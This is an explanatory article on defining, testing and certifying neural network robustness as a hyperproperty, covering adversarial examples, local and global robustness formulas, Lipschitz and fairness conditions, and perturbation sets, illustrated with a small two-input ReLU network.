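# Robustness and Hyperproperties of Neural Networks: How to Define, Test and Certify the Effect of Small Input Changes

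## Neural networks, small input changes and properties of several runs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the fields of a loan application, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of many simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in these steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network can be very accurate and still produce a different output when someone changes the input by an amount too small for a person to notice. A network is robust when small changes to its input do not change its output in ways that matter.

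Research on robustness draws on machine learning, which supplied the attacks on networks and the training methods that resist them, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs. Verification also contributed the idea of a hyperproperty, a requirement that may relate several runs of the same system. Many robustness requirements are hyperproperties, as are monotonicity (a higher income never lowers a credit score) and individual fairness (similar applicants get similar decisions).

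### How a network computes its output

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from the input through a series of layers to the output. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines each layer as two steps. The first multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. The second applies a non-linear activation function to each result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this second step, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. ReLU splits the input space into regions, and the network follows one linear formula within each region.

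A classifier usually computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For scores z1, z2 and so on, class i gets e^(zi) divided by the sum of e^(zj) over all classes j, so scores of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, call the largest of these numbers the network's confidence. In a network with two classes, a confidence of 0.99 means that one score exceeds the other by about 4.6, not necessarily that the label is right 99% of the time. On the boundary between two classes, both have the same score, so the confidence cannot exceed 0.5.

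### A network with two inputs

Practical networks have far too many weights for anyone to follow by hand. A much smaller one comes from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

output = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The inputs are never negative, so the first ReLU has no effect. The second contributes x1 − x2 when x1 is the larger input and 0 otherwise. The output therefore equals x1 + max(x1, x2), which ranges from 0 at (0, 0) to 2 wherever x1 = 1.

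In the paper, this output is a plain number. A threshold of 1.25 turns the network into a classifier. Inputs with an output of at most 1.25 are in class A, and the rest are in class B. The reference input below is (0.5, 0.5), which has output 1 and so belongs to class A. The boundary between the classes has two straight pieces, one for each linear formula. It is the vertical line x1 = 0.625 where x1 is at least as large as x2, and the slanted line x1 + x2 = 1.25 where x2 is larger.

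### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is a change to an input, taken from a stated set of allowed changes. The radius ε is the size of the largest allowed perturbation, measured with a chosen distance. The maximum distance, or ℓ∞, is the largest change in any single coordinate. The Euclidean distance, or ℓ2, is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ and about 0.14 in ℓ2.

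With many inputs, the choice between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance can reverse which of two changes counts as larger, though with two inputs it hardly matters. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 inputs) with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both. The single-pixel change is therefore larger in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2, so a radius means little unless the distance is specified.

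### Adversarial examples

The theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues with first observing the problem empirically, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to look for the nearest image, in Euclidean distance, that the network put in a different class. The resulting images, which they called adversarial examples, looked almost the same as the originals to a person.

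One of their networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. It made no errors on its training images and had an error rate of 1.64% on test images. Perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, since random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of only 5%.

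Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that networks give wrong answers to adversarial inputs with high confidence, and attributed this weakness mainly to the networks' linear nature. An example shows why linearity could make small input changes matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 inputs and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If each input moves by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14.

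Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool a network from a different training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They perturbed test images to fool a network trained on the first half and scaled the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel. A network of the same design trained on the second half misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

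The 2013 paper tentatively suggested that a network can do well on a test set despite these failures because adversarial examples are extremely improbable. A test set rarely or never contains one, yet they lie close to virtually every test image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. The comparison cannot be exact, because a ReLU network is continuous, so an input that it misclassifies by a clear margin is surrounded by a small region of other misclassified inputs. But in 784 dimensions that region can be such a minute share of the neighbourhood that random draws will almost always miss it.

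### Runs, trace properties and hyperproperties

The vocabulary for requirements of this kind comes from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). A trace, or run, is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one execution. Clarkson and Schneider model a system as the set of all its traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it when all the system's traces are in that set, so one can check each trace separately. "The program never writes to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property.

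For a feed-forward network, the 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues treats a run as the list of values in every layer, starting with the input. On the input (0.2, 0.8), the example network computes the sums 1 and −0.6, then the ReLU values 1 and 0, then the output 1. The calculation has no randomness, so the input determines the whole run, and a requirement on all runs is a requirement on all inputs.

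Some requirements cannot be checked one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider's leading example is non-interference, a security policy that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formulated in 1982. It requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. No single run can show a breach, because the low-clearance user's observations must be compared with those in another run without the secret commands. Such requirements can be expressed as hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, one for each system that the requirement permits, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all its runs together.

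Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, applies non-interference to neural networks. Some inputs are public and the rest secret, and any two inputs that agree on the public part must give exactly the same output. Suppose x2 is the secret input of the example network. With x1 = 0.5, the output is 1.0 when x2 = 0.2 and 1.4 when x2 = 0.9, so the network violates the requirement. Anyone who knows x1 and the output can calculate x2 whenever x2 is larger than x1. Wurm considers the exact requirement wrong for trained models, because a network will violate it if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, typically by a margin far too small to matter. Practitioners want the output not to depend *appreciably* on the secret. Robustness over all inputs has much the same form, with "nearby inputs" in place of "equal public inputs".

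A k-safety property is a hyperproperty whose violation can always be shown by at most k runs. Non-interference in a deterministic system is 2-safety, since two runs are enough to expose a leak. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) give examples from lending in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is 1-safety, because one decision can violate it. "A person who is denied a loan should still be denied it if their income falls" is 2-safety. In their largest example, k is 20. A controller for a simulated lunar lander plays ten games from one starting position and ten from an easier one, and must win at least as many of the easier games.

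Clarkson and Schneider proved two facts about k-safety that matter for the methods applied to networks:

- Removing runs from a system never breaks a k-safety property, so a proof for a large set of inputs also holds for every smaller set inside it. Other hyperproperties can lack this feature. A program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is, but if one removes every run except those that output the secret, it leaks.
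- A k-safety property of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. Verification tools for single runs can therefore handle pairs as well, at the price of a larger problem.

A limit on an average is not a k-safety property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the mean response time over all executions. However many slow responses an observer collects, enough fast ones in other executions could bring the mean back down. The example network's average output over all its inputs is 7/6, or about 1.17, which is below the threshold, although single outputs reach 2. Test accuracy is also an average, so it can be high even if a small change to almost any given image could make the network fail.

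### One reference input or every pair

Local robustness means that the output stays acceptable for every allowed perturbation of one given input. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why this property concerns single runs, even though its definition mentions both the original and the perturbed input. The original input is fixed, so its class is known before the check starts. For (0.5, 0.5) that class is A, so the output of each neighbouring run must be at most 1.25. If the allowed ℓ∞ radius is 0.2, the input (0.7, 0.7) violates this requirement by itself, because its output is 1.4.

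Global robustness is a condition on all pairs of nearby inputs in the input domain, and no run has a known correct answer. The input (0.6, 0.6) gives 1.2 and class A, while (0.65, 0.65) gives 1.3 and class B. Neither result is wrong by itself, but together they show that the class can change within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05. Fukuda and colleagues note that local robustness has one free input and global robustness has two. For an MNIST image, that means 1,568 unknown pixel values instead of 784.

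Global robustness takes more work to check, but it covers more inputs. As Boetius and Leue point out, local results give no guarantee for inputs far from those checked, and a network in use will very likely receive such inputs. The strictest global requirement, that nearby inputs never differ in class, is too strict, because any network that assigns two classes on a connected domain has a boundary with close pairs of inputs on either side. Workable versions relax this requirement, for instance by tolerating small changes in score or ignoring low-confidence inputs.

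### Three kinds of evidence

A counterexample is a concrete input, or group of inputs, on which a requirement fails, and one is enough to refute the requirement. Suppose every input within ℓ∞ distance 0.13 of (0.5, 0.5) must be in class A. The input (0.63, 0.63) gives 1.26, which refutes this requirement. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a requirement for all inputs in a set or to return a counterexample. Fukuda and colleagues note that verifiers that approximate the network can return spurious counterexamples, so it is worth checking each one by running the network on it.

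Random sampling can estimate how often the requirement fails. About 1.9% of the inputs in that same square around (0.5, 0.5) belong to class B, and a large random sample would come close to this figure. But a sample of only 100 inputs would contain no failures about one time in seven, and a tester who stopped there could easily conclude that the network is robust at this radius.

A proof can cover every input in a set at once, even when the set is infinite and testing could never check them all. If the radius is 0.1, neither x1 nor x2 can exceed 0.6, so x1 + max(x1, x2) is at most 1.2 and every input in the square is in class A. This proof does not cover (0.65, 0.5), which lies just outside the square and belongs to class B.

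## Stating the requirement as a formula

Researchers use "robustness" for several requirements, and a network can satisfy one of them while failing another. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, checked a small image classifier against three definitions around each test image. The classifier satisfied one definition for all the images, another for 34% of them and the third for none. A requirement therefore has to be stated exactly before anyone can test or prove that a network meets it.

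In the formulas below, D is the input domain, N(x) is the network's numerical output for input x, class(x) is the class the network assigns to x, and d is the chosen distance. The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ⇒ means "implies".

### Requirements around one input

Local robustness at a reference input x₀, with radius ε, is the statement

∀x ∈ D: d(x, x₀) ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x₀)

Only x varies, so one run of the network is enough for a counterexample. The example network satisfies this formula at (0.5, 0.5) for every ℓ∞ radius up to 0.125, the distance to the class boundary. The claim must state the radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, points out that every classifier is robust at every point when the radius is 0.

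Casadio and colleagues use a version called classification robustness, which replaces class(x₀) with the correct label. Because x₀ lies in its own neighbourhood, this requirement fails whenever the network misclassifies x₀, so it measures accuracy and robustness together. For training, they recommend in the same paper comparing the network's output on the perturbed input with its output at x₀, which keeps accuracy and robustness as separate goals with separate weights.

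Another variant requires the probability of the correct class to stay above a threshold η. It suits training because probabilities change gradually, whereas the predicted class changes abruptly. If η is at least 0.5, the correct class must have the highest probability, since the others share less than half. A lower threshold doesn't guarantee this. With η = 0.4, a probability of 0.41 for the correct class would meet the requirement even if a wrong class had 0.45.

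### Limits on a numerical output

Some networks produce a quantity such as a braking force, and a user may want nearby inputs to give nearby outputs everywhere in the domain. Fukuda and colleagues call a network (ε, δ)-globally robust in one of its outputs if

∀x, x′ ∈ D: d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ

Both x and x′ vary, so a counterexample needs two runs. In the example network, shifting each input by at most 0.1 changes x1 and max(x1, x2) by at most 0.1 each. The output therefore changes by at most 0.2, so the network is (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust. No smaller δ works, because moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) raises the output from 1 to 1.2. Notation varies between papers. Boetius and Leue, for example, use δ for the input radius and ε for the output change.

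This formula permits the whole change of δ to happen over a tiny distance. Suppose that an output stays at 0 until its single input reaches 0.5, climbs to 0.2 by 0.501 and stays there. It is (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust despite its steep ramp. Lipschitz continuity rules out such ramps by limiting the output change in proportion to the input change:

∀x, x′ ∈ D: |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

The number K is the Lipschitz constant. A counterexample again needs two runs. The smallest possible K is 2 for the example network, in ℓ∞ distance, and 200 for the ramp. Every ReLU network has some finite K, so saying only that a network is Lipschitz continuous is uninformative. Boetius and Leue stress that the size of the constant matters.

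A Lipschitz constant K guarantees (ε, Kε)-robustness for every ε, but the ramp shows that the reverse does not hold. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, notes that applying the Lipschitz condition only to pairs of inputs within ε of each other does not weaken it, whatever ε is. A straight path between two distant inputs divides into short steps, and the limits for the steps add up to the limit for the whole path.

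Both conditions also have local versions in which x′ stays fixed at a reference input, so one run is enough to give a counterexample. Casadio and colleagues compared these local versions on small networks for clothing images and road signs. Training with a Lipschitz penalty raised the share of images that met the (ε, δ) condition from 0.5% to 100% for clothing and from 0% to 97% for road signs. None of their networks met the Lipschitz condition for any image. These percentages depend on the constants they chose, but they show that a demanding condition can help in training even when nobody can verify it afterwards.

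### Monotonicity

A network is monotone (non-decreasing) in input i if raising that input alone never lowers the output:

∀x, x′ ∈ D: (xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xₖ = x′ₖ for every other input k) ⇒ N(x) ≤ N(x′)

A counterexample needs two runs. The formula must also require the other inputs to stay equal, a condition that Boetius and Leue's printed formula omits. Without it, two inputs with the same xᵢ would satisfy xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ in either order, so their outputs would have to be equal. The output could then depend only on xᵢ. The example network would fail this version for x2, because going from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.3) raises x2 but lowers the output from 1.8 to 0.4.

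Under the correct formula, the example network is monotone in x2 even though x2 has a weight of −1 in ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose x2 rises by t and x1 stays the same. Since x1 + x2 is never negative on this domain, ReLU(x1 + x2) rises by exactly t. ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so ReLU(x1 − x2) falls by at most t and the total cannot fall. At x1 = 0.5, raising x2 from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the output at 1, and raising it to 0.8 gives 1.3.

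Inspecting the signs of the weights would therefore have given the wrong answer. The answer also depends on the domain, because if inputs could be negative, raising x2 from −1 to −0.5 at x1 = 0.5 would lower the output from 1.5 to 1.

### The same class for similar inputs

For a classifier, the plain form of global robustness is

∀x, x′ ∈ D: d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

Individual fairness has the same structure, with people in place of images and a separate allowance δᵢ for each feature. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, write it as

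∀x, x′ ∈ D: (|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every feature i) ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

A bank might allow a small difference in income, no difference in existing debt and any difference in gender. If every non-sensitive feature has an allowance of 0, the formula covers only pairs of people who differ in nothing but sensitive attributes such as gender. Khedr and Shoukry call this special case individual discrimination. A counterexample to either global robustness or individual fairness needs two runs.

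Dependency fairness covers one sensitive attribute s with A possible values. It requires the class to stay the same whichever value s takes:

∀x ∈ D: class(x with s = 1) = class(x with s = 2) = … = class(x with s = A)

Boetius and Leue's formula compares A runs at once, one for each value. Two runs are normally enough to show a violation, because if the classes are not all equal, at least two of them differ. Ties are the exception, since the formula is satisfied if all the runs share a top-scoring class. Three runs can violate it even though every pair shares a top-scoring class, for example if one run ties between classes 1 and 2, another between 2 and 3, and the third between 1 and 3.

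They consider dependency fairness too simple, because a developer can satisfy it just by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network. Doing so is known not to ensure fairness in practice, since other inputs can carry much the same information.

### Why the plain global definition fails

If a classifier on a connected domain satisfies the plain definition of global robustness for some ε above 0, it must be constant. Any two inputs a and b can be connected by a series of steps no longer than ε. By the definition, the two ends of each step have the same class, so a and b have the same class too.

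For the example network with ε = 0.05, the route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) takes 20 steps, and the class changes on the step from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.65, 0.65). A smaller ε only adds steps. The input (0.625, 0.5) lies on the boundary and belongs to class A, while (0.625 + t, 0.5) belongs to class B for every positive t up to 0.375, so the two inputs can be arbitrarily close. Individual fairness has the same problem whenever a continuous feature has an allowance above 0.

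Wurm (2024) describes an exception that relies on ties. The example is a classifier with one input and two scores, which are equal throughout a strip of width 1. If either tied class counts as acceptable, any two inputs up to 1 apart share an acceptable class, although the classifier gives different answers on the two sides of the strip. Wurm calls such functions very artificial and does not expect ordinary training to produce them.

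Numerical outputs don't have this problem because a ReLU network's output changes continuously, even where the predicted class switches. A requirement on the class itself has to exempt some pairs of inputs.

### Exempting some pairs

One approach divides the domain into parts by its categorical features, which take separate values such as "employed" and "unemployed". Khedr and Shoukry create one part for each combination of these values and report the percentage of parts without a counterexample. Athavale and colleagues explained in 2024 that this approach suits fairness better than robustness because two inputs in different parts never count as close. The class may therefore change freely between parts, and a confident error that appears when one category changes is not detected.

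The plain definition still applies within each part, so changing only the continuous inputs can never change the class. For example, a loan classifier with a positive allowance for income could treat employed and unemployed applicants differently, but it could not reject anyone for having too low an income.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class, written ⊥, which means that the model declines to answer. Their condition is

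∀x, x′ ∈ D: d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = ⊥ or class(x′) = ⊥ or class(x) = class(x′)

A strip of ⊥ then separates the regions of any two ordinary classes. In the terminology of *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, ε is the shortest distance across the boundary.

A model can satisfy this condition by answering only where it is locally robust with radius ε/2. If two inputs at most ε apart received different ordinary classes, their midpoint, which lies within ε/2 of both, would have to belong to both classes. Leino and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to check local robustness with little computation. The top score must exceed every other score by more than the radius times the sum of the two scores' constants.

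For the example network, let class A have the constant score 0 and class B the score N(x) − 1.25. Their Lipschitz constants in ℓ∞ distance are 0 and 2. With ε = 0.1, the radius is 0.05, so the gap between the scores must exceed 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The model returns ⊥ when N(x) is between 1.15 and 1.35, which covers about 14% of the domain. It now returns ⊥ for both (0.6, 0.6) and (0.65, 0.65), so they no longer form a counterexample.

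The condition does not limit how often the model declines to answer. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy it trivially by labelling every input ⊥. Ideally, only inputs unlike real data would receive ⊥. Boetius and Leue see an advantage in allowing ⊥ for images of pure noise, where a lack of robustness does little harm. The condition also allows confident errors, as long as they lie far enough from the regions of other classes.

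Athavale and colleagues use the network's confidence instead, on the assumption that confidence is low near a boundary. Their 2024 condition applies to a pair if at least one of the two inputs has a confidence above a threshold τ:

∀x, x′ ∈ D: d(x, x′) ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

This is the asymmetric condition. Their 2026 paper adds a symmetric version, which applies only to pairs where conf(x′) > τ as well. A counterexample to either condition, like one to the ⊥ condition, needs two runs. If the asymmetric condition holds at one threshold, the symmetric condition holds at that threshold and every higher one.

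Athavale and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a dog. Suppose a network classifies it as a dog with 95% confidence, but as a cat with 60% confidence after a few pixels are changed. If τ is 80%, this violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. They consider the symmetric condition reasonable if the system rejects all answers with a confidence below 80%, since it would then never act on "cat". An attacker could still make the system withhold its answer, which may be harmful in some uses.

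### A worked example with one input

The 2026 paper proves that the two conditions differ using a classifier with one input x and scores of x and 0 for its two classes. It picks the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative. The softmax function gives the first class the probability eˣ / (eˣ + 1), which equals 0.75 at x = ln 3, or about 1.1. By symmetry, the second class reaches 0.75 at x = −ln 3.

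Let τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to opposite classes are at least 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, apart. This is more than 1.5, so the symmetric condition holds. The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are exactly 1.5 apart. The classifier picks the first class at 1.1 with a confidence just above 0.75 and the second class at −0.4 with a confidence of about 0.60, so this pair violates the asymmetric condition. For this classifier and τ, the asymmetric condition holds up to a radius of ln 3 and the symmetric condition up to 2 ln 3.

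### When confidence is a poor guide

If no input reaches the threshold, both confidence conditions hold without restricting the network. Athavale and colleagues point out this risk in both papers. In 2026 they searched for inputs that reach the threshold in each network they tested, and found them in all but one, a network for aircraft collision avoidance. Their proofs for that network could therefore hold only because no input reaches the threshold.

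The example network shows how much can depend on the scale of the scores. Take the two scores from above, 0 and N(x) − 1.25, and multiply both by the same positive number. Every input keeps its class, but the confidence changes. The results for τ = 0.8 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 are as follows:

| Multiplier | Highest confidence | Asymmetric condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | Holds, as no input qualifies | Holds, as no input qualifies |
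| 10 | Above 0.999 | Fails for (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6) | Holds |
| 100 | Above 0.999 | Fails for (0.65, 0.65) and (0.6, 0.6) | Fails for the same pair |

A proof of either condition is therefore informative only if the network's confidence is informative. Athavale and colleagues point to separate research on reducing miscalibration, the gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy. Unlike the confidence, the ⊥ class does not depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the scores by 10 also multiplies their Lipschitz constants by 10, so the same inputs receive ⊥.

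### Writing the formula for a verifier

Boetius and Leue give a single format for requirements on one or more runs. An ordinary property consists of a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a network satisfies it if every input in the first set leads to an output in the second. For a hyperproperty with v runs, the input set contains groups of v inputs, and the output set contains groups of v inputs together with their v outputs. The output set has to include the inputs because requirements such as Lipschitz continuity limit the change in output relative to the change in input.

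Many verifiers accept only simple sets, such as a range for each input and "at least 0" for the output. Boetius and Leue therefore describe more complicated sets with two small auxiliary networks, which they build by hand to be exact. One generates the inputs to compare, and the other returns a number that is at least 0 if and only if the outputs are acceptable.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the example network is (0.1, 0.15)-globally robust. The generating network takes x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two shifts, each between −0.1 and 0.1. It returns the original input and the shifted one, with any coordinate outside the domain moved to the nearest edge. Two copies of the example network process these inputs, and the checking network returns 0.15 − |N(x) − N(x′)|. For the input (0.5, 0.5) and two shifts of 0.1, the result is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, which shows a violation. If δ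 is 0.2 instead of 0.15, the result never falls below 0. The four parts form one larger network, so a verifier for single runs can check the requirement if it accepts networks of this shape.

VNN-LIB, the common query language for verifiers, was slow to support such requirements. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 assumed one network with a single input and a single output, so users had to merge the copies into one model file. The verifier then could not share intermediate results between the copies, and it checked a different file from the one in use. Version 2.0 lets a query refer to several applications of the same network, so users can state requirements on pairs directly.

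Queries often contain the negation of the requirement. To check the asymmetric condition, Athavale and colleagues ask the verifier for two close inputs that the network assigns to different classes, at least one of them with high confidence. If no such pair exists, the condition holds.

### Robust but wrong

A constant classifier is perfectly robust but useless. If the threshold of the example network were 2.5 instead of 1.25, it would assign every input to class A and satisfy plain global robustness, individual fairness and dependency fairness at any radius. Apart from those that mention the correct label, the definitions in this section compare a network's outputs only with one another, so a network that is confidently wrong throughout a large region can satisfy them all.

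Accuracy has to be added as a separate condition. Leino and colleagues measure verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the network is both correct and provably robust at a given radius. At radius 0 this equals ordinary accuracy, and at any radius the constant classifier scores no higher than its ordinary accuracy.

Robustness can also conflict with correctness. Casadio and colleagues note that a data set may contain ambiguous images whose class ideally should change when the image changes slightly. Requiring robustness around those images could make the network less accurate.

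### Which definition to use

For a classifier, local robustness suits cases where particular inputs matter, such as a set of reference images with known labels. A guarantee for unseen inputs needs a global definition, and which one to use depends on how the system handles doubtful answers. If the system acts on every answer, the asymmetric condition is safer because it protects each confident decision against any change of class. If the system rejects answers below a confidence threshold, the symmetric condition with the same threshold matches its behaviour. The ⊥ class suits a model that may decline to answer and whose confidence scores are unreliable.

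For a controller with a numerical output, an (ε, δ) limit is usually the easiest to interpret. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic conditions should not lead to drastically different control actions. An engineer can set ε from the error of the distance sensor and δ from the largest acceptable jump in braking. A Lipschitz limit is better if even very small input changes must have proportionally small effects, but it is harder to meet. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) applies a local condition equivalent to the (ε, δ) limit around each training point, with the expectation that the networks would do better on it than on the stricter Lipschitz condition.

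For a risk score, monotonicity is appropriate for each feature whose effect on risk has an undisputed direction, such as missed payments in a credit score. Similar people should also receive similar scores. One can express this by combining Khedr and Shoukry's allowances for each feature with a limit δ on the difference in score. This version avoids the boundary problem, although any later approval cut-off will still separate some nearly identical applicants.

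Confidence conditions are a weaker choice for decisions about people because they leave out everyone whose result is uncertain. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues tested a network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to assess the risk of reoffending. They found two inputs with different ethnicities that the network classified differently, one of them with a confidence of 96.9%. They could prove fairness only for decisions with a confidence above 99.9%.

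## Choosing which input changes count

The formulas above work with any distance d and any radius ε, so the application should determine both. More generally, we can define a perturbation set S(x) that contains every input the requirement treats as equivalent to x. Local robustness then means that class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ in S(x). One such set is a ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of x. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a different example, a street sign under varying amounts of snow. Sets like the snow example are hard to write down by hand, so some researchers learn them from data.

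### From the application to a perturbation set

A good starting point is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work. For a driverless car, it might include motorways in daylight and light rain but exclude snow. Regulators also use this concept. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two specifications for describing the domain in automated driving, PAS 1883:2020 and ISO 34503:2023.

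The operational design domain determines which inputs belong in D and limits S(x). If light rain is inside the domain, the requirement should cover the change from a dry scene to a rainy one. If snow is outside the domain, the network need not be robust to it, but the system needs a way to detect it.

Different sources of error lead to sets of input changes with different shapes. Random sensor noise often has no strict upper limit, so a bounded set has to leave out some rare cases. Suppose the noise on each value of a 32-by-32 colour image follows a normal distribution. A limit of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of the noise on a single value, but the image has 3,072 values, and on average about eight of them would exceed the limit. A limit of five standard deviations covers every value in at least 99.8% of images.

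A calibration error changes many input values together. If a camera makes everything up to 5% too bright, one number describes the whole change, and a set of allowed changes that lets each pixel vary separately is far too large.

In tabular data, each column has its own unit and measurement error. Suppose a lender rescales incomes of 0 to 200,000 euros and ages of 0 to 100 years to the range from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.01 then means 2,000 euros or one year. That is too small for incomes rounded to the nearest 5,000 euros, which can be off by 2,500, and needlessly large for ages taken from passports. A yes-or-no field can only flip, so a shift of 0.01 has no meaning. For binary inputs, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests the ℓ0 distance, which counts how many inputs change.

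A single radius does not suit inputs measured with different accuracy, as the example network shows. Let x1 be a temperature from 0 to 100 °C and x2 a pressure from 0 to 10 bar, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The thermometer is accurate to 1 °C, or 0.01 after rescaling, and the pressure gauge to 1 bar, or 0.1. At (0.6, 0.4), the output is 1.2, which is class A. Within the two sensors' errors, x1 never exceeds 0.61 and x2 stays below x1, so the output is at most 1.22 and the class cannot change. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 would also allow (0.7, 0.4), which has output 1.4 and belongs to class B, although the thermometer's error cannot be that large. A radius of 0.01 would avoid this false alarm but leave out most of the pressure gauge's error range.

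If there is an attacker, the set of input changes has to include everything the attacker can do, however unlikely by chance. The changes may not have to be small. For example, Carlini and colleagues point out that a malware writer can alter a program in any way that preserves its harmful behaviour. Prompts to language models need other sets, such as rewordings with the same meaning.

### What a radius means in an image

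Digital images usually store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each one change by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Every other value can change at the same time. This radius is common in research, but the changes are not always invisible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked 330 people to spot perturbed images. The researchers used 8/255 for their example of a highly perturbed image and 1/255 for one that might be difficult to recognise.

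Rotating an image by 2 degrees is barely visible, but it can move the image far outside this ball. Take a 299 by 299 pixel image whose left half is black and right half is white. The rotation tilts the line between the halves and moves its ends by about 5 pixels. Roughly 780 pixels switch between black and white, each changing by 255 levels, or about 32 times the radius. These are less than 1% of the pixels, but a single one would be enough to put the rotated image outside the ball. An ℓ∞ ball that included this rotation would need a radius of 1 and would then contain every possible image.

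Rotations and shifts are better described by an angle and two distances. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They tried 775 combinations on each test image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

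Training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave little or no protection, with networks scoring 1% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10 in the same test. Robustness to one perturbation set may therefore not carry over to another. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so these scores do not measure how often a 2-degree rotation would cause an error.

### Common-corruption benchmarks

Nobody can list every picture that fog or a dirty lens might produce, so benchmarks use a fixed sample of simulated effects. The best-known one is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced to measure performance under ordinary disturbances instead of worst-case attacks. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) lists its 15 types of corruption:

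- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital effects: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five levels of severity. Applying them all to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million test images.

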